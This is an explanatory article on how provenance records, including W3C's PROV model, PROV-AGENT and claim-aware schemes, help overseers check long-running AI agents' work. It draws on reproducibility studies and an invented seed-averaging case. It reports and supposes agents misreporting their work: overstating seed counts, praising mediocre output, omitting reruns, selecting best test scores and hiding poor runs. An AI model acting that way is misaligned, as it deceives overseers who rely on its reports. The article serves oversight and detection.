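# Provenance Records for Overseeing Long-Running AI Agents

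## What a provenance record is and what an overseer asks of it

Provenance is a record of the inputs, activities and responsible parties that produced a piece of data. The word comes from the art trade and from archives, where it means the ownership history of a painting or a bundle of papers. Computer scientists use it for the history of files, tables and charts. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model of provenance. W3C's plain-language guide to the model, *PROV Model Primer* (2013), lists uses for these records, including deciding whether to trust a piece of information, verifying that the steps behind a result met given requirements, and reproducing the result. An image's size is metadata but not provenance, because it doesn't show where the image came from.

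Provenance records now have a new use in overseeing AI agents. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps. At each step it runs a command or opens a file, reads the result, and chooses what to do next. Agents now work for hours or days with nobody watching and then report what they did. The overseer is whoever must judge that work: a reviewer, an auditor, a regulator, or sometimes an automated checker. Overseers rarely have time to redo the work themselves.

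Suppose a company leaves an agent for three days to compare two methods, A and B, of training a small model. The agent is to train the model ten times with each method, each time from a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), and average the test scores. On the third day it reports, "B beats A by 3.1 points, averaged over ten seeds." The company is the operator, meaning that it runs the agent and holds its records. Those records contain ten completed runs of A, nine completed runs of B, and one run of B that crashed.

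The agent's sentence is a claim, a checkable statement about what the agent did or found. Part of the claim is wrong, and the operator can find that out.

### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. The code around it, called the harness, turns it into an agent. The harness builds the prompt, sends it to the model, and checks the reply for a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run some program. It then runs the program, adds the result to the prompt, and repeats the process. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that splits an agent into a harness, a sandbox where the model's code runs, and a session. The session is an append-only log of events, meaning that new entries go at the end and never overwrite old ones. Anthropic keeps the log outside the harness so that if one harness crashes, a new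 one can fetch it and continue from the last event. An overseer can read the same log as a trace, the time-ordered record of one run's model calls, tool calls and results.

The model cannot see the whole trace when it writes its report, because long work overflows its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. An engineering post by Anthropic describes two remedies. Compaction replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. A context reset clears the window and starts a fresh agent from a handoff note. Both discard detail, and the harness can recover the original messages only if it stored them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 of model credits per project. A software fault led to 14 resets in one project and five in the other. The agent lost some of its accumulated context at every reset,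 though Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this made the finished papers worse. Other agents have no end date. Those in Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) are idle most of the time, start a short run when an event arrives, and carry over to the next run only what they saved.

The agent could therefore have put the wrong number in the invented report without being dishonest. On day one it noted a plan to run ten seeds per method. By day three it had that note and two averages, but the crash was no longer in its context. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) describes how such errors become entrenched when an agent retrieves its own earlier summary, asserts the content as something it remembers, and summarises it again, until a groundless claim appears to have several grounds.

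Agents are also poor judges of their own work. In Anthropic's engineering post, agents tended to praise their own output even when a human could see that it was mediocre. The post's remedy was a separate evaluator, which was easier to make sceptical than the agent that did the work. Agents can also misreport what they did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found that one model's write-up left out reruns that were clearly visible in its transcript.

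*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, sorts the links in an agent's record by where they came from. The harness emits some links as it runs, a person or a model infers others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest, for instance by citing a source. The survey ranks declared links as the weakest. This applies to what the agent writes in the trace as well as in the final report. The trace includes the reasoning that the model wrote before acting, but that reasoning is the model's own account, whereas the error message from the crashed training run came from the machine.

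### Entities, activities and PROV agents

A trace lists steps in order of time, but order alone does not establish that one step depended on another. A provenance record adds links that record these dependencies. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), which defines the PROV data model in full, has three core classes. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as a data set or one version of a web page. An activity, such as running a program or editing a file, occurs over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent is a person, organisation, piece of software or anything else that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. This is much wider than the AI sense of "agent", so "PROV agent" is the safer name. An AI agent and the company that runs it are both PROV agents. Most of the entities in an AI agent's record are artifacts, meaning stored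 objects such as data files, programs, logs and reports.

Four relations connect these classes: an activity *used* an entity, an entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity, an activity *wasAssociatedWith* a PROV agent, and one entity *wasDerivedFrom* another. The names are in the past tense because the record covers what happened, not what someone planned. In W3C's diagrams, the arrows point from later things to earlier ones.

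That direction suits someone who starts from a doubtful result. In the W3C primer's worked example, a blogger called Betty sees what looks like an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She can follow the links back from the chart to the step that drew it, then to a table of figures grouped by region, and then to the government data set and list of regions used to make the table. The record associates Derek, who works for a chart company, with both the drawing and the grouping, so Betty also learns whom to ask. This chain of links from an artifact back to everything behind it is the artifact's lineage.

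Derivation is the hardest of the four relations to record. For one entity to be derived from another, an activity must have used the older entity and generated the new one, and the older entity must also have had some influence on it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting is not derived from that paint. W3C leaves it to others to determine when an entity had such influence. An AI agent's harness can log that the agent opened a file of scores a minute before it wrote its report, but this doesn't establish whether the scores influenced the report.

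In the invented case, method A's half of the graph has the same shape as method B's. Without it, six nodes remain. Three are entities: the training script for B, B's score file, and the report. Two are activities: the training of B, and the comparison, in which the agent averages the scores and writes up the result. The last is a PROV agent, the AI agent itself. The links between them are these:

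- The training of B *used* the training script.
- B's score file *wasGeneratedBy* the training of B.
- The comparison *used* B's score file.
- The report *wasGeneratedBy* the comparison.
- The report *wasDerivedFrom* B's score file.
- The training and the comparison each *wasAssociatedWith* the AI agent.

An overseer who traces the report back reaches the training script in four steps and finds nothing wrong, because the graph would look the same if all ten training runs of B had finished. To see the crash, the overseer needs the training node split into ten activities, nine that generated a score and one that ended in an error. W3C lets whoever keeps the record choose the level of detail, and researchers who extend its model for AI agents have to choose it again for prompts, model calls and memory.

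Scientists needed such graphs before AI agents existed. A workflow system is software that runs a declared sequence of computing steps and tracks their inputs and outputs. A biologist might declare that one program cleans a set of DNA sequences, the next aligns them with a reference genome, and a third counts the differences. The system then runs the programs in that order, passing each one's output to the next. With dozens of steps, thousands of files and settings that change between attempts, nobody can tell from a finished chart which version of which program produced it, and notebooks kept by hand fall behind. Because the system launches every step, it can record the provenance automatically as it runs them. W3C's model represents the declared sequence as a "plan" that a PROV agent follows. An AI agent usually has no such plan, or departs from the one it has, because the model picks each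 step after seeing the result of the last, so the harness has to record the steps as they happen.

### Four questions about one record

An overseer looking at the record of the three days still has to determine four things: whether anyone altered it afterwards, whether it includes everything relevant, whether the run can be replayed, and whether the agent's claim follows from the record. Confirming any one of these doesn't confirm the other three, as small changes to the invented case show.

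Suppose someone at the company wants the result to stand, and a week later types a tenth score into B's file, close to the average of the other nine. The claim now follows from the record, but the record is false. Operators can defend against this with methods such as hash chains, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so that a later edit creates a mismatch. Such a record is tamper-evident, meaning that an overseer can detect an edit even though nothing prevented it.

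Such a defence covers only what reached the record. Suppose the agent rented a second machine, trained with method B on five more seeds, got poor scores and deleted them, all through a connection that the harness did not log. The record would pass any test for tampering because no entry was changed, but it would be missing the evidence against B. The overseer would need something from outside the record, such as the bill for the second machine, to notice the omission.

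A record can also be genuine and complete enough to test the claim, but impossible to replay. For example, the harness might have stored every command and score but not the text of the model's replies. The overseer then can't replay the run without the missing replies, but can still count nine scores for B. If the harness did store every reply, the replay will run without trouble and reproduce the nine successes, the crash, and the erroneous sentence about ten seeds.

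Checking whether the claim follows is different, because the overseer has to compare the content of the claim with that of its source. Wang and colleagues point out that PROV has no relation for this, so they add "support" and "contradict" to the model. They keep both separate from derivation, which shows where content came from but not whether it was transformed correctly. In the invented case, the report derives from B's score file but also contradicts it.

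How much the contradiction matters depends on why B's tenth training run failed. Suppose A's ten scores average 71.0 and B's nine average 74.1. The 3.1-point difference is then calculated correctly, and only "ten seeds" is wrong. If the run stopped because a disk filled up, the omission does little harm, since averaging nine scores instead of ten raises the standard error by only about 5%. But if it crashed because method B sometimes makes training unstable, leaving it out makes B look better than it is. Had the unstable model scored 50, B's average would fall to 71.7 and its lead to 0.7 points. With a score below 43.1, B would fall behind A. An overseer can tell a full disk from unstable training only if the record includes the crashed run's error log, and an agent that treats the crash as a nuisance has little reason to keep that log.

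### Replay, re-execution and truth

Replay means running the recorded steps again, using the recorded model outputs and other recorded inputs instead of live ones. Engineers already build something similar into agents so that they can recover from failures. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes software that saves the result of every step that touches the outside world. After a failure, the program runs again, skips the steps that have saved results, and uses those results to rebuild its state. An agent in the middle of a weeks-long order for machine parts can therefore carry on after a restart. Prakash treats durability and correctness as separate problems. An overseer can use the same technique to step through what happened, and can rerun the steps that take little compute, for instance by feeding the recorded scores to the averaging script to check whether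 the result is 3.1.

Re-execution means running the work again live, with new model calls or new computation. It takes about as many resources as the original run, and it may go differently, since a model can answer the same prompt differently and may then run different experiments. It provides new evidence about the two training methods, but poor evidence about what happened during the three days in question. If the overseer reruns the crashed seed and it finishes, there are now ten scores for B, but the agent's claim to have averaged ten was still false when the agent made it.

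A claim can pass both replay and re-execution and still be false. Suppose the test questions were also in the training data used only by method B. The 3.1 points would still follow from an intact and complete record. A replay would return exactly the same figure and a re-execution would return something close to it, but B might be no better than A on questions it had not seen. To find the fault, the overseer would have to trace B's training data back to its source files and compare those with the test.

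## Why saved computations so often fail to run again

To re-execute an agent's work, or even to rerun its averaging script, an overseer needs programs that still run. Many scientists now publish their code and data with their papers, which provides good evidence of how often saved programs still run. Several teams have downloaded thousands of these programs and tried to run them, and most failed.

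Most of these tests used Jupyter notebooks, which are files that combine code, explanatory text and the code's output. The code is divided into cells, which the user can run one at a time and in any order. A number beside each cell shows where the author's last run of it came in the sequence. Because the file keeps the author's output, a tester can run the code again and compare the new output with the saved one. A notebook is therefore a simple provenance record, with a program, its results and a rough order of steps. It doesn't include the versions of the program's dependencies, the software libraries it loads.

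### How many published programs still run

For *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) searched PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, for articles that mentioned both Jupyter and GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The March 2023 search led to 3,467 articles and 2,660 repositories (shared project folders) with at least one notebook. For each notebook it attempted, their automated pipeline set up the Python version the notebook named, installed the libraries, ran every cell once from top to bottom, and compared the new output with the saved output. They made no repairs by hand. They had run almost the same pipeline on a smaller collection in 2021.

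| Notebooks remaining after each step | 2023 run | 2021 run |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 27,271 | 9,625 |
| Written in Python | 22,578 | 8,160 |
| Attempted | 15,817 | 4,169 |
| Libraries installed | 10,388 | 2,684 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 | 396 |
| Gave identical results | 879 | 245 |

In the abstract, Samuel and Mietchen say that the 15,817 notebooks had declared dependencies, meaning that their authors had listed the required libraries in a standard file. But according to the results section, only 11,818 notebooks were in repositories with such a file. For the rest, the pipeline installed Anaconda, a large bundle of scientific libraries. It must therefore have attempted at least 3,999 of the 15,817 notebooks without a list of the libraries they needed.

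Installation failed for about a third of the attempted notebooks. Samuel and Mietchen could not establish why, but they suspect the problem lay in other libraries that the listed ones require. Of the 10,388 remaining notebooks, 9,100 stopped with an error. In 6,588 cases Python could not find or load a library, even though the installation had apparently succeeded. Only 5.6% of the attempted notebooks gave the original results, compared with 5.9% in 2021.

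These are percentages of notebooks rather than of research projects. Repositories with ten or more notebooks supplied 76% of the collection, so one careful or careless author can count dozens of times. The pipeline also stopped at errors that a person might have tried to fix. In *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026) ran 19 notebooks by hand, using code from papers that *Nature* published in 2024. They read the documentation, looked up error messages, searched the papers for missing files, and spent up to an hour on errors that installing libraries didn't fix. Two notebooks gave the expected results, one of them after they changed a file path as the documentation explained. Two more might have worked with more time. Of the other 15, 11 needed data files that the papers' authors had not supplied. Nineteen notebooks are too few for a reliable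 failure rate, but they suggest that an hour of human effort rarely helps when the data are missing.

Notebooks outside biomedicine and outside journals do no better. Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, in *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, collected 1.45 million notebooks from GitHub repositories created between 2013 and April 2018. Removing duplicates and unusable files left 1,159,166. They tried to run the 863,878 Python notebooks whose cell numbers gave a single possible order, with a limit of five minutes each. Of these, 24.11% finished without an error and 4.03% gave the original results.

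Of the notebooks that did finish, 83% gave different results in Pimentel and colleagues' study, but only 27% did in Samuel and Mietchen's. The method of comparison may explain part of the gap. Samuel and Mietchen used a tool made for comparing notebooks, while the earlier study matched the outputs as text, which can count a harmless difference as a failure. If the invented agent's averaging script printed 3.0999999999 on a second machine instead of 3.1, the texts wouldn't match, even though no overseer would care about the difference.

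*Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (Hossain and Koop, 2025) proposes scoring results from 0 to 1 instead of labeling them "identical" or "different". The method treats two decimal numbers as equal if they differ by no more than a billionth, and it scores an array of numbers by the share that match. Hossain and Koop tried it on 15 notebooks. Such a score separates rounding from real change, but an overseer can't rely on it alone, because an array in which 99 of 100 numbers match scores 0.99 even if the one that changed is the main result.

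Programs in R, a language for statistics, also fail often. Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, retrieved 2,109 replication packages, which bundle the data and code behind a published result, from the Harvard Dataverse, an online archive. The team ran the 9,078 R files in these packages in a clean environment with three versions of R and about 200 popular libraries, allowing an hour per file. On the first attempt, 74% of the files failed. The failure rate fell to 56% when a program made simple repairs before each run, such as removing file paths that existed only on the author's computer and installing libraries that the code mentioned. Trisovic and colleagues treat running to the end as necessary but not sufficient for reproducing a result, so these figures can't be compared with the shares of notebooks that gave identical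 results.

A failed rerun leaves a published result unchecked but doesn't refute it. When code does run, outsiders can find mistakes in it. Samuel and Mietchen mention an epidemiological paper that was published with a notebook. Other researchers used the notebook to repeat the computation, and the paper was later retracted.

### What breaks, and which remedies help

Programmers have three common defences against these failures. Pinning a version means naming the exact release of a library, such as pandas 1.5.3, so the installer doesn't fetch the newest one. A container packages a program with its libraries and the parts of the operating system they need. A saved copy, called an image, can be started later on another machine. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents do.

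Missing dependencies caused the most failures in the automated notebook studies, stopping 29% of attempts in Pimentel and colleagues' study. Only 14% of the notebooks came with declared dependencies, and installing these dependencies failed for 75,059 of 118,483 notebooks. Some lists referred to files that were no longer available, while others contained mistakes or worked only if the user had already installed something else. Even a list that installed cleanly could be incomplete. Library errors stopped 45% of the notebooks with declared dependencies but only 31% of those without, probably because the latter got the whole Anaconda bundle.

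Pinning can't supply a library the author forgot to list. It also works only while the named release is available. One notebook failed for Kashiwa and colleagues because they could not download the release it specified. A container image avoids both problems if the author saves it while the program still works, because the image holds the libraries themselves.

A program can also run to the end with the wrong version of a library and print different numbers. If an author lists a library without a version, the installer fetches a recent one, which may calculate something differently. Samuel and Mietchen compared the results of the 1,203 notebooks that ran. Of the 324 that gave different results, only one had declared dependencies, while at least 353 of the 879 that gave identical results had. Randomness or changing data could also alter results, but Samuel and Mietchen would not expect those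 causes to correlate so strongly with whether the author had declared dependencies. This is still only a correlation, and authors who list their libraries may be more careful in other ways too. Pinned versions and saved images both address this cause, and pinning takes fewer resources.

Outside services are harder to preserve. By 2023, 122 of the GitHub repositories that the biomedical articles cited had disappeared, including all 49 that Samuel and Mietchen had found missing in 2021. Workflow systems have the same weakness, although they declare their steps and run them in a fixed order. In *Why Workflows Break*, Zhao and colleagues (2012) studied shared workflows written for Taverna, a system that scientists used to link online databases and analysis services. They found that the workflows decayed largely because the outside resources they relied on were unstable. A container preserves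 the program that calls a service but not the service itself. Pinned versions and hashes don't help either, so the only protection is to save a copy of what the service returned.

Missing data files ended 12.6% of attempts in Pimentel and colleagues' study and 7.9% in Samuel and Mietchen's. Often the author had left the data out of the repository, or the code pointed to a folder on the author's own computer. An image solves this only if the author copies the data into it. A data set can also change while its name and address stay the same, so that the program runs on different data without an error message. A content hash can't restore a lost file, but it can detect this change. If the author recorded the hash of the original file, a tester who downloads the new one will see that the hashes differ.

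Other failures come from the way people use notebooks. Suppose one cell sets a counter to 0, a second adds 1 to it, and a third prints it. If the author runs the second cell twice, the notebook displays 2, but anyone who runs the three cells in order will get 1. Programmers call this hidden state, because the result depends on something that happened in the session but isn't visible in the code. Editing or deleting a cell after running it can have the same effect. Pimentel and colleagues found cells out of order in 36% of the notebooks whose order they could determine. In 77% the cell numbers had gaps, which means that the author had rerun or deleted something. A gap doesn't prove that hidden state affected the result, since the extra step may have changed nothing. But 14.5% of attempts ended because the code used a name that nothing had defined, a typical symptom of hidden state. Some of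 these errors may have occurred because the researchers ran the cells in their numbered order.

Containers, pinned versions and hashes don't solve the problem of hidden state, because they preserve the program and its environment but not what the author did during the session. Restarting the session and running everything from the top fixes this.

Even when everything else matches, a program that draws random numbers without a recorded seed will produce different output each time, as will one that prints the current time. Saving the seed removes much of this variation, but running the program in a container does not. Content hashes are poorly suited to comparing such results, because a change in the last decimal place produces a new hash, just as a completely different answer does.

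### How much containers recover afterwards

Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, tested how well containers could get old notebooks to run again, using 443 notebooks in 116 repositories from the biomedical collection. For each repository, their software read any dependency list, scanned the notebooks for other libraries the code loaded, and built a container with all of them. It then ran the notebooks and compared the results cell by cell.

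The containers fixed installation in 64 of the 96 repositories where it had previously failed. But only 59 of the 443 notebooks ran without errors, and only 15 matched the original in every code cell. In 238 notebooks, no more than a fifth of the cells matched. Errors from missing modules rose from 80 to 172, and errors from missing files rose from 26 to 93. Most of that increase came from notebooks that used to stop at installation and now ran far enough to reach these errors. Some notebooks needed passwords for online storage, which no software could reconstruct. Another 114 contained code whose output can vary from run to run, such as random numbers or the current time.

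This was a hard test for containers because the software had to build them years later from incomplete information. A notebook's code shows which libraries it loads but not which versions, and every container started from Python 3.10, although some notebooks used versions as old as 2.7. An image saved when the author finished the work would have held the right versions. The study is therefore better evidence of how little anyone can reconstruct afterwards than of what a container can preserve if someone saves it in time. Its 15 full matches can't be compared directly with the 5.6% in the earlier study, because the sample was the first 100 repositories in the collection plus a random addition.

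### Lessons for an agent's record

The operator of an AI agent has an advantage over these testers, because the harness runs during the work and can record the environment along with the steps. That means saving the container image, or at least its hash, and the exact version of every library. One record at the start of the run isn't enough, because agents install and upgrade software as they go.

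Suppose that, in the invented case, the agent trained the model with method A on the first day, upgraded a library overnight, and trained with method B on the second. Part of the 3.1-point difference might then come from the upgrade. The overseer could see that the conditions differed if the harness saved the library versions with each training run, but if it saved them only once, the comparison would look fair. A record of the environment can therefore help the overseer check whether the claim is true, as well as help others run the programs again.

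The operator should also test the rerun as soon as the work is done. Pimentel and colleagues advise running notebooks from top to bottom before sharing them, and checking the dependencies in a clean environment. On the last day of a project, a file left out of the saved work is probably still on the disk and a forgotten library is still installed, whereas two years later someone has to guess what was missing. Such tests can be quick. Samuel and Mietchen's 2023 run took 43 days for 15,817 notebooks, or about four minutes each, including time lost to a power failure and storage faults.

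Training twenty small models again would take far longer than four minutes. But the harness could copy the saved scores and the averaging script into an empty sandbox and run the script within seconds. If the script depended on a value left over from the agent's earlier session, it would fail. If it required ten scores for each method, it would stop at method B, which has only nine, and the overseer would learn of the missing run before reading the report. A script that averages however many scores it finds would print 3.1 without an error. The rerun is therefore a better check if the script also tests the assumptions behind the agent's claim.

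The harness should save what outside services returned. An agent may read web pages, query databases and download data sets during a run, and the model itself often runs on another company's servers. The harness already receives these responses, so it can keep copies, although storing them costs money. It should save the content as well as the address, because an overseer who visits the address a year later may find a changed page, a login screen or nothing.

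### Where agents differ from published code

These studies measure how often saved computations fail when people keep records by hand and gain little from doing so, so their failure rates don't predict how often an agent's programs would fail to run again. Trisovic and colleagues note that researchers often have no incentive to prepare code for reuse. R has several libraries that record provenance, but the team found no use of them in over 2,000 replication packages. Two of the packages used a tool for preserving the software environment. A harness that records library versions automatically should do much better on dependencies. It may do no better on outside services, which can disappear however careful the operator is.

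These studies also provide little evidence about concealment. When an author forgets to upload a data file, the program visibly fails. But if the invented agent had hidden some poor runs of B, its programs would still run, so a successful rerun is not evidence that the agent reported every run.

The other difference is that a notebook or workflow is itself a program, so its code determines the steps when a tester runs it. The agent's three days of work produced no such program, and the agent might take different steps if restarted. The overseer can rerun only the individual programs that the agent launched, in the order recorded in the trace.

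An agent works more like a person using a computational notebook than like a workflow system. It tries something, edits the code, reruns part of it and moves on, often in a session that keeps variables in memory, so hidden state can build up as it does in a notebook. But a notebook keeps only the latest version of each cell, and a deleted cell leaves only a gap in the numbering. A harness can log every command as it runs, including those the agent later overwrites. If an overseer found a counter at 2, for example, the log could show that the agent had added 1 twice.

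## Choosing what to record about an agent's run

An agent can make thousands of model calls in three days, and a harness that logs them all can still leave out what the overseer needs. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reports an improvement in accuracy when its own experiment log contains a smaller gain or none. The false claim may be in one of the model's replies and the evidence against it a file path in a tool's output, with no link between them. An operator can avoid this by listing the overseer's likely questions before the run starts and working out what the harness must store to answer each one.

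### Working back from the questions

Yin and colleagues list five questions a scientist might ask about an agent's work. The first five rows below apply them to the invented comparison of methods A and B. The last row comes from *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, in which Aryan and Ekaputra describe a provenance system they built for agents that write software.

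| Question about the run | What the harness must store |
|---|---|
| Where did the 3.1 points come from? | The averaging script, the score files it read, and the training runs that produced them |
| What supports "ten seeds"? | The claim itself, and the exact place in the files that it rests on |
| Who or what accepted the result? | The verdict, and the name and version of the person or program that gave it |
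| Did anyone change the agent's course? | Each human instruction, and the step it changed |
| What did the agent discard? | Failed, rejected and replaced runs, with the reasons |
| What did the agent try to do but couldn't? | Each blocked action, and the rule that blocked it |

Ordinary logs often omit blocked actions, or record the refusal without the reason. In a sample trace from Aryan and Ekaputra, a command has the status "blocked", the reason "policy: no network commands", and the policy's number. Suppose the invented agent tried to repeat B's crashed run, and the harness refused because the agent had used up its computing budget. Without a record of the refusal, the overseer would think the agent had never tried to repeat the run.

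Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, ask who is answerable when an agent does harm. They define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm in the run as it happened, minus its probability in the same run with that party's decisions removed or neutralised. The run without those decisions never took place, so no log contains the second probability and someone has to estimate it. They also consider what each party knew, or should reasonably have known, beforehand, which a record can help more to establish. For example, if the harness stores the exact prompt from which the agent wrote its report, the overseer can see whether the crash was still in the agent's context.

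The overseer also needs to know what the agent planned to do in order to find out what it left out. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes retrospective provenance, which covers what ran, from prospective provenance, which describes the planned steps. If the agent planned ten runs of B and finished nine, the record looks complete unless it includes the plan. An agent's plan is usually a few informal sentences somewhere in the trace, but the harness could require the agent to state the methods, seeds and measure of success in a fixed format before training begins. If the agent later changed the plan, the harness would keep both versions.

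### PROV-AGENT and its classes

Operators have no agreed list of fields to copy. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes an open-source research assistant, cites a survey that found no shared scheme for what an agent's run should record. One of the more developed candidates appeared in August 2025, when Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extended W3C's model so that an AI agent's actions and ordinary computing steps could appear in the same graph. They took some of their terms from the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Their main additions are these:

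- An *AIAgent* is a PROV agent, so the graph can assign responsibility to it as it would to a person or an organisation.
- An *AgentTool* is an activity: one execution of a tool by the agent. It *used* the tool's inputs and generated its output.
- An *AIModelInvocation* is also an activity: one call to a model. The graph links it to the model's name, provider and settings.
- A *Prompt* is an entity, the input that the call *used*.
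- *ResponseData* is an entity, the model's reply. It *wasGeneratedBy* the call and *wasAttributedTo* the agent.

When a tool execution depends on a model's reply, the graph links the AgentTool to the AIModelInvocation with the relation *wasInformedBy*. Ordinary computing steps are Tasks, which belong to Workflows and Campaigns. A Task uses and generates DomainData, such as settings, results and pointers to files. It also generates SchedulingData, which records where it ran, and TelemetryData, such as its processor and disk use. Because an agent's output is the same kind of object as a Task's output, an ordinary program can use an agent's decision as it would a sensor reading. A single search can therefore follow a chain of steps that includes both agent actions and ordinary Tasks.

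The same term in W3C's vocabulary can record different relationships in different systems. Aryan and Ekaputra use *wasInformedBy* to link each action to the one immediately before it, which records order. In PROV-AGENT, the same link means that a tool execution depended on a particular model call. A query that follows these links would return a timeline from the first system and a set of dependencies from the second.

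Souza and colleagues implemented their model by extending Flowcept, an open-source program. Flowcept's *Data Schemas* reduces the model's classes to three types of record: a Workflow for the whole run, a Task for each unit of work, and a Blob for a stored file or other large object. Model calls and tool executions are Tasks labeled as such. According to the *Task Data Schema*, a Task can include its inputs (`used`), outputs (`generated`), start and end times, machine, status, error output (`stderr`) and the identifier of the agent responsible (`agent_id`).

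*LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* prints a real record of this kind, from a chemistry calculation on the Frontier supercomputer. The inputs include the two fragments left when a hydrogen atom breaks away from a molecule. The outputs include the name of the broken bond and the energy needed to break it. The status is FINISHED, and the start and end times are 0.06 seconds apart.

This simple format can lose some of the links. PROV-AGENT connects each tool execution to the model calls that informed it. According to its documentation, Flowcept expresses this connection through `agent_id`, which is the same for every task by one agent. After three days, thousands of tasks might share an `agent_id`, so that field alone couldn't identify the model call behind a particular command, and the operator should also fill in the fields for a task's parent and dependencies. The version of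 Flowcept in the 2025 paper recorded only the agent's identifier and name, although PROV-AGENT can represent more, such as the version of the agent's tools.

### Tracing a bad decision in 3D printing

Souza and colleagues illustrate PROV-AGENT with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors collect data on each layer as the printer makes it. A physics model on a supercomputer then predicts how different control decisions would affect the coming layers, and another program scores those decisions. An AI agent sends the scores to a language model, GPT-4o, and uses the reply to choose what the printer should do next. The agent also considers its previous decisions, so one mistake can affect everything printed after it, and a print can have thousands of layers.

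If the agent makes a surprising decision at layer 2, one of the paper's five queries retrieves the prompt and reply behind it. The query traces the decision back to the tool execution that generated it, then to the model call that informed the tool. An engineer can then check the scores in the prompt. If they were wrong, the fault lies in an earlier step. If they were right, the engineer can look more closely at the model's reply.

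Another query traces an error's source and effects. It goes back from the faulty decision through the model's reply, the scores and the physics model to the sensor data, then forward to every later decision and result that depended on the faulty one. In this example, the forward search returns all the later layers because each decision uses the one before. Some of those layers might have been the same without the error. To find out which, the engineers would have to repeat the later calculations with the decision corrected.

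The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the team demonstrated the queries on a workflow that imitated the printer's. The demonstration showed that software can retrieve the answers from the graph. The team did not test whether overseers catch more errors with such a graph than with ordinary logs, which would have required planting errors and comparing what separate groups of engineers found.

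Flowcept also has an AI agent that turns plain questions into database queries, so an overseer doesn't have to know a query language. Souza and colleagues tested several language models on 20 questions for which people had written the correct queries. With full instructions, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 both scored about 0.97 out of 1 when GPT was the judge. When Claude was the judge, GPT-4 scored 0.91 and Claude Opus 4 scored 0.94. In a live demonstration with the chemistry workflow, a scientist asked how many atoms the parent molecule had. The agent added up the atoms in all the molecules and answered 81 instead of 9. Newer models should do better, but an agent asked "How many runs of B finished?" could make a similar mistake by counting a trial run. The overseer should therefore read the generated query as well as the answer.

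### Claims as objects in the record

In PROV-AGENT, the invented agent's report would be a single piece of data. A query could retrieve the whole report but not the claim about ten seeds on its own, because the claim is only part of the report's text. Yin and colleagues' August 2026 proposal gives each claim its own identifier.

An "individual" is any object under inspection, such as a program, a draft, a table or a claim. An "operator" is an event, such as a revision, that derives new individuals from old ones. A "fitness record" stores an evaluator's verdict on one individual and the evaluator's version. An "archive" is a selected set, such as the results an agent decided to keep. Other records identify the run, the worker or instrument that produced each event, and any human intervention.

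Each claim in this scheme includes references to its evidence. It can also include an evidence binding, which records the field a person or program read, the value found there, and how that value bears on the claim. A checker then marks the claim as supported, unsupported, contradicted, or in need of human review. In one of the paper's examples, a draft reports a result as 87.4, but the binding points to a table of measurements where the value is 84.7, so the checker records a failure and both numbers.

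*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most of the unsupported numbers were real values reported for the wrong experiment, measure or run. These values exist in the agents' files, so a check that only searches for a matching value will accept them. Linking each claim to an exact row and column lets a checker compare it with the result it is supposed to describe.

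Like Wang and colleagues, Yin and colleagues record derivation separately from support. When a program extracts a claim from a draft, the draft becomes the claim's parent, but the evidence is the experiment log bound to the claim.

The scheme also keeps discarded work. If an agent removes a candidate from an archive, the harness adds a removal event and leaves the earlier entries in place. If a claim turns out to be false, the old claim stays with a new verdict attached, and the corrected claim gets a new identifier.

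Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, provide evidence that discarded work is worth keeping. They tested two automated research systems, and both tended to report the experiments with the best test scores, even when the training or validation results were weak. Choosing by test score inflates the reported result, but a reader of the finished paper sees only the winning experiment. When they asked a language model to detect this flaw and three others from the papers alone, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance level. It was right 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

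Yin and colleagues propose the claim-aware profile as a design but report no test of it with reviewers. They suggest measuring how quickly reviewers find unsupported claims in AI-written manuscripts with and without claim records. They say the comparison group should have the best existing records, so that the new scheme isn't compared with a weak alternative.

Studies of similar tools suggest that linking claims to evidence makes people more sceptical, though not always more careful. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested readers on a chatbot's claims about data, with errors planted in some of the claims. Readers who could inspect the analysis steps behind each claim seemed to judge the wrong claims less accurate than did readers who got program code or no explanation. *PaperTrail* (2026) gave 26 researchers a tool that linked an AI model's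 answers to claims and evidence in scientific papers. The researchers trusted these answers less than answers with ordinary citations, but edited the text in much the same way. The tool was slow and complicated, and the researchers were short of time.

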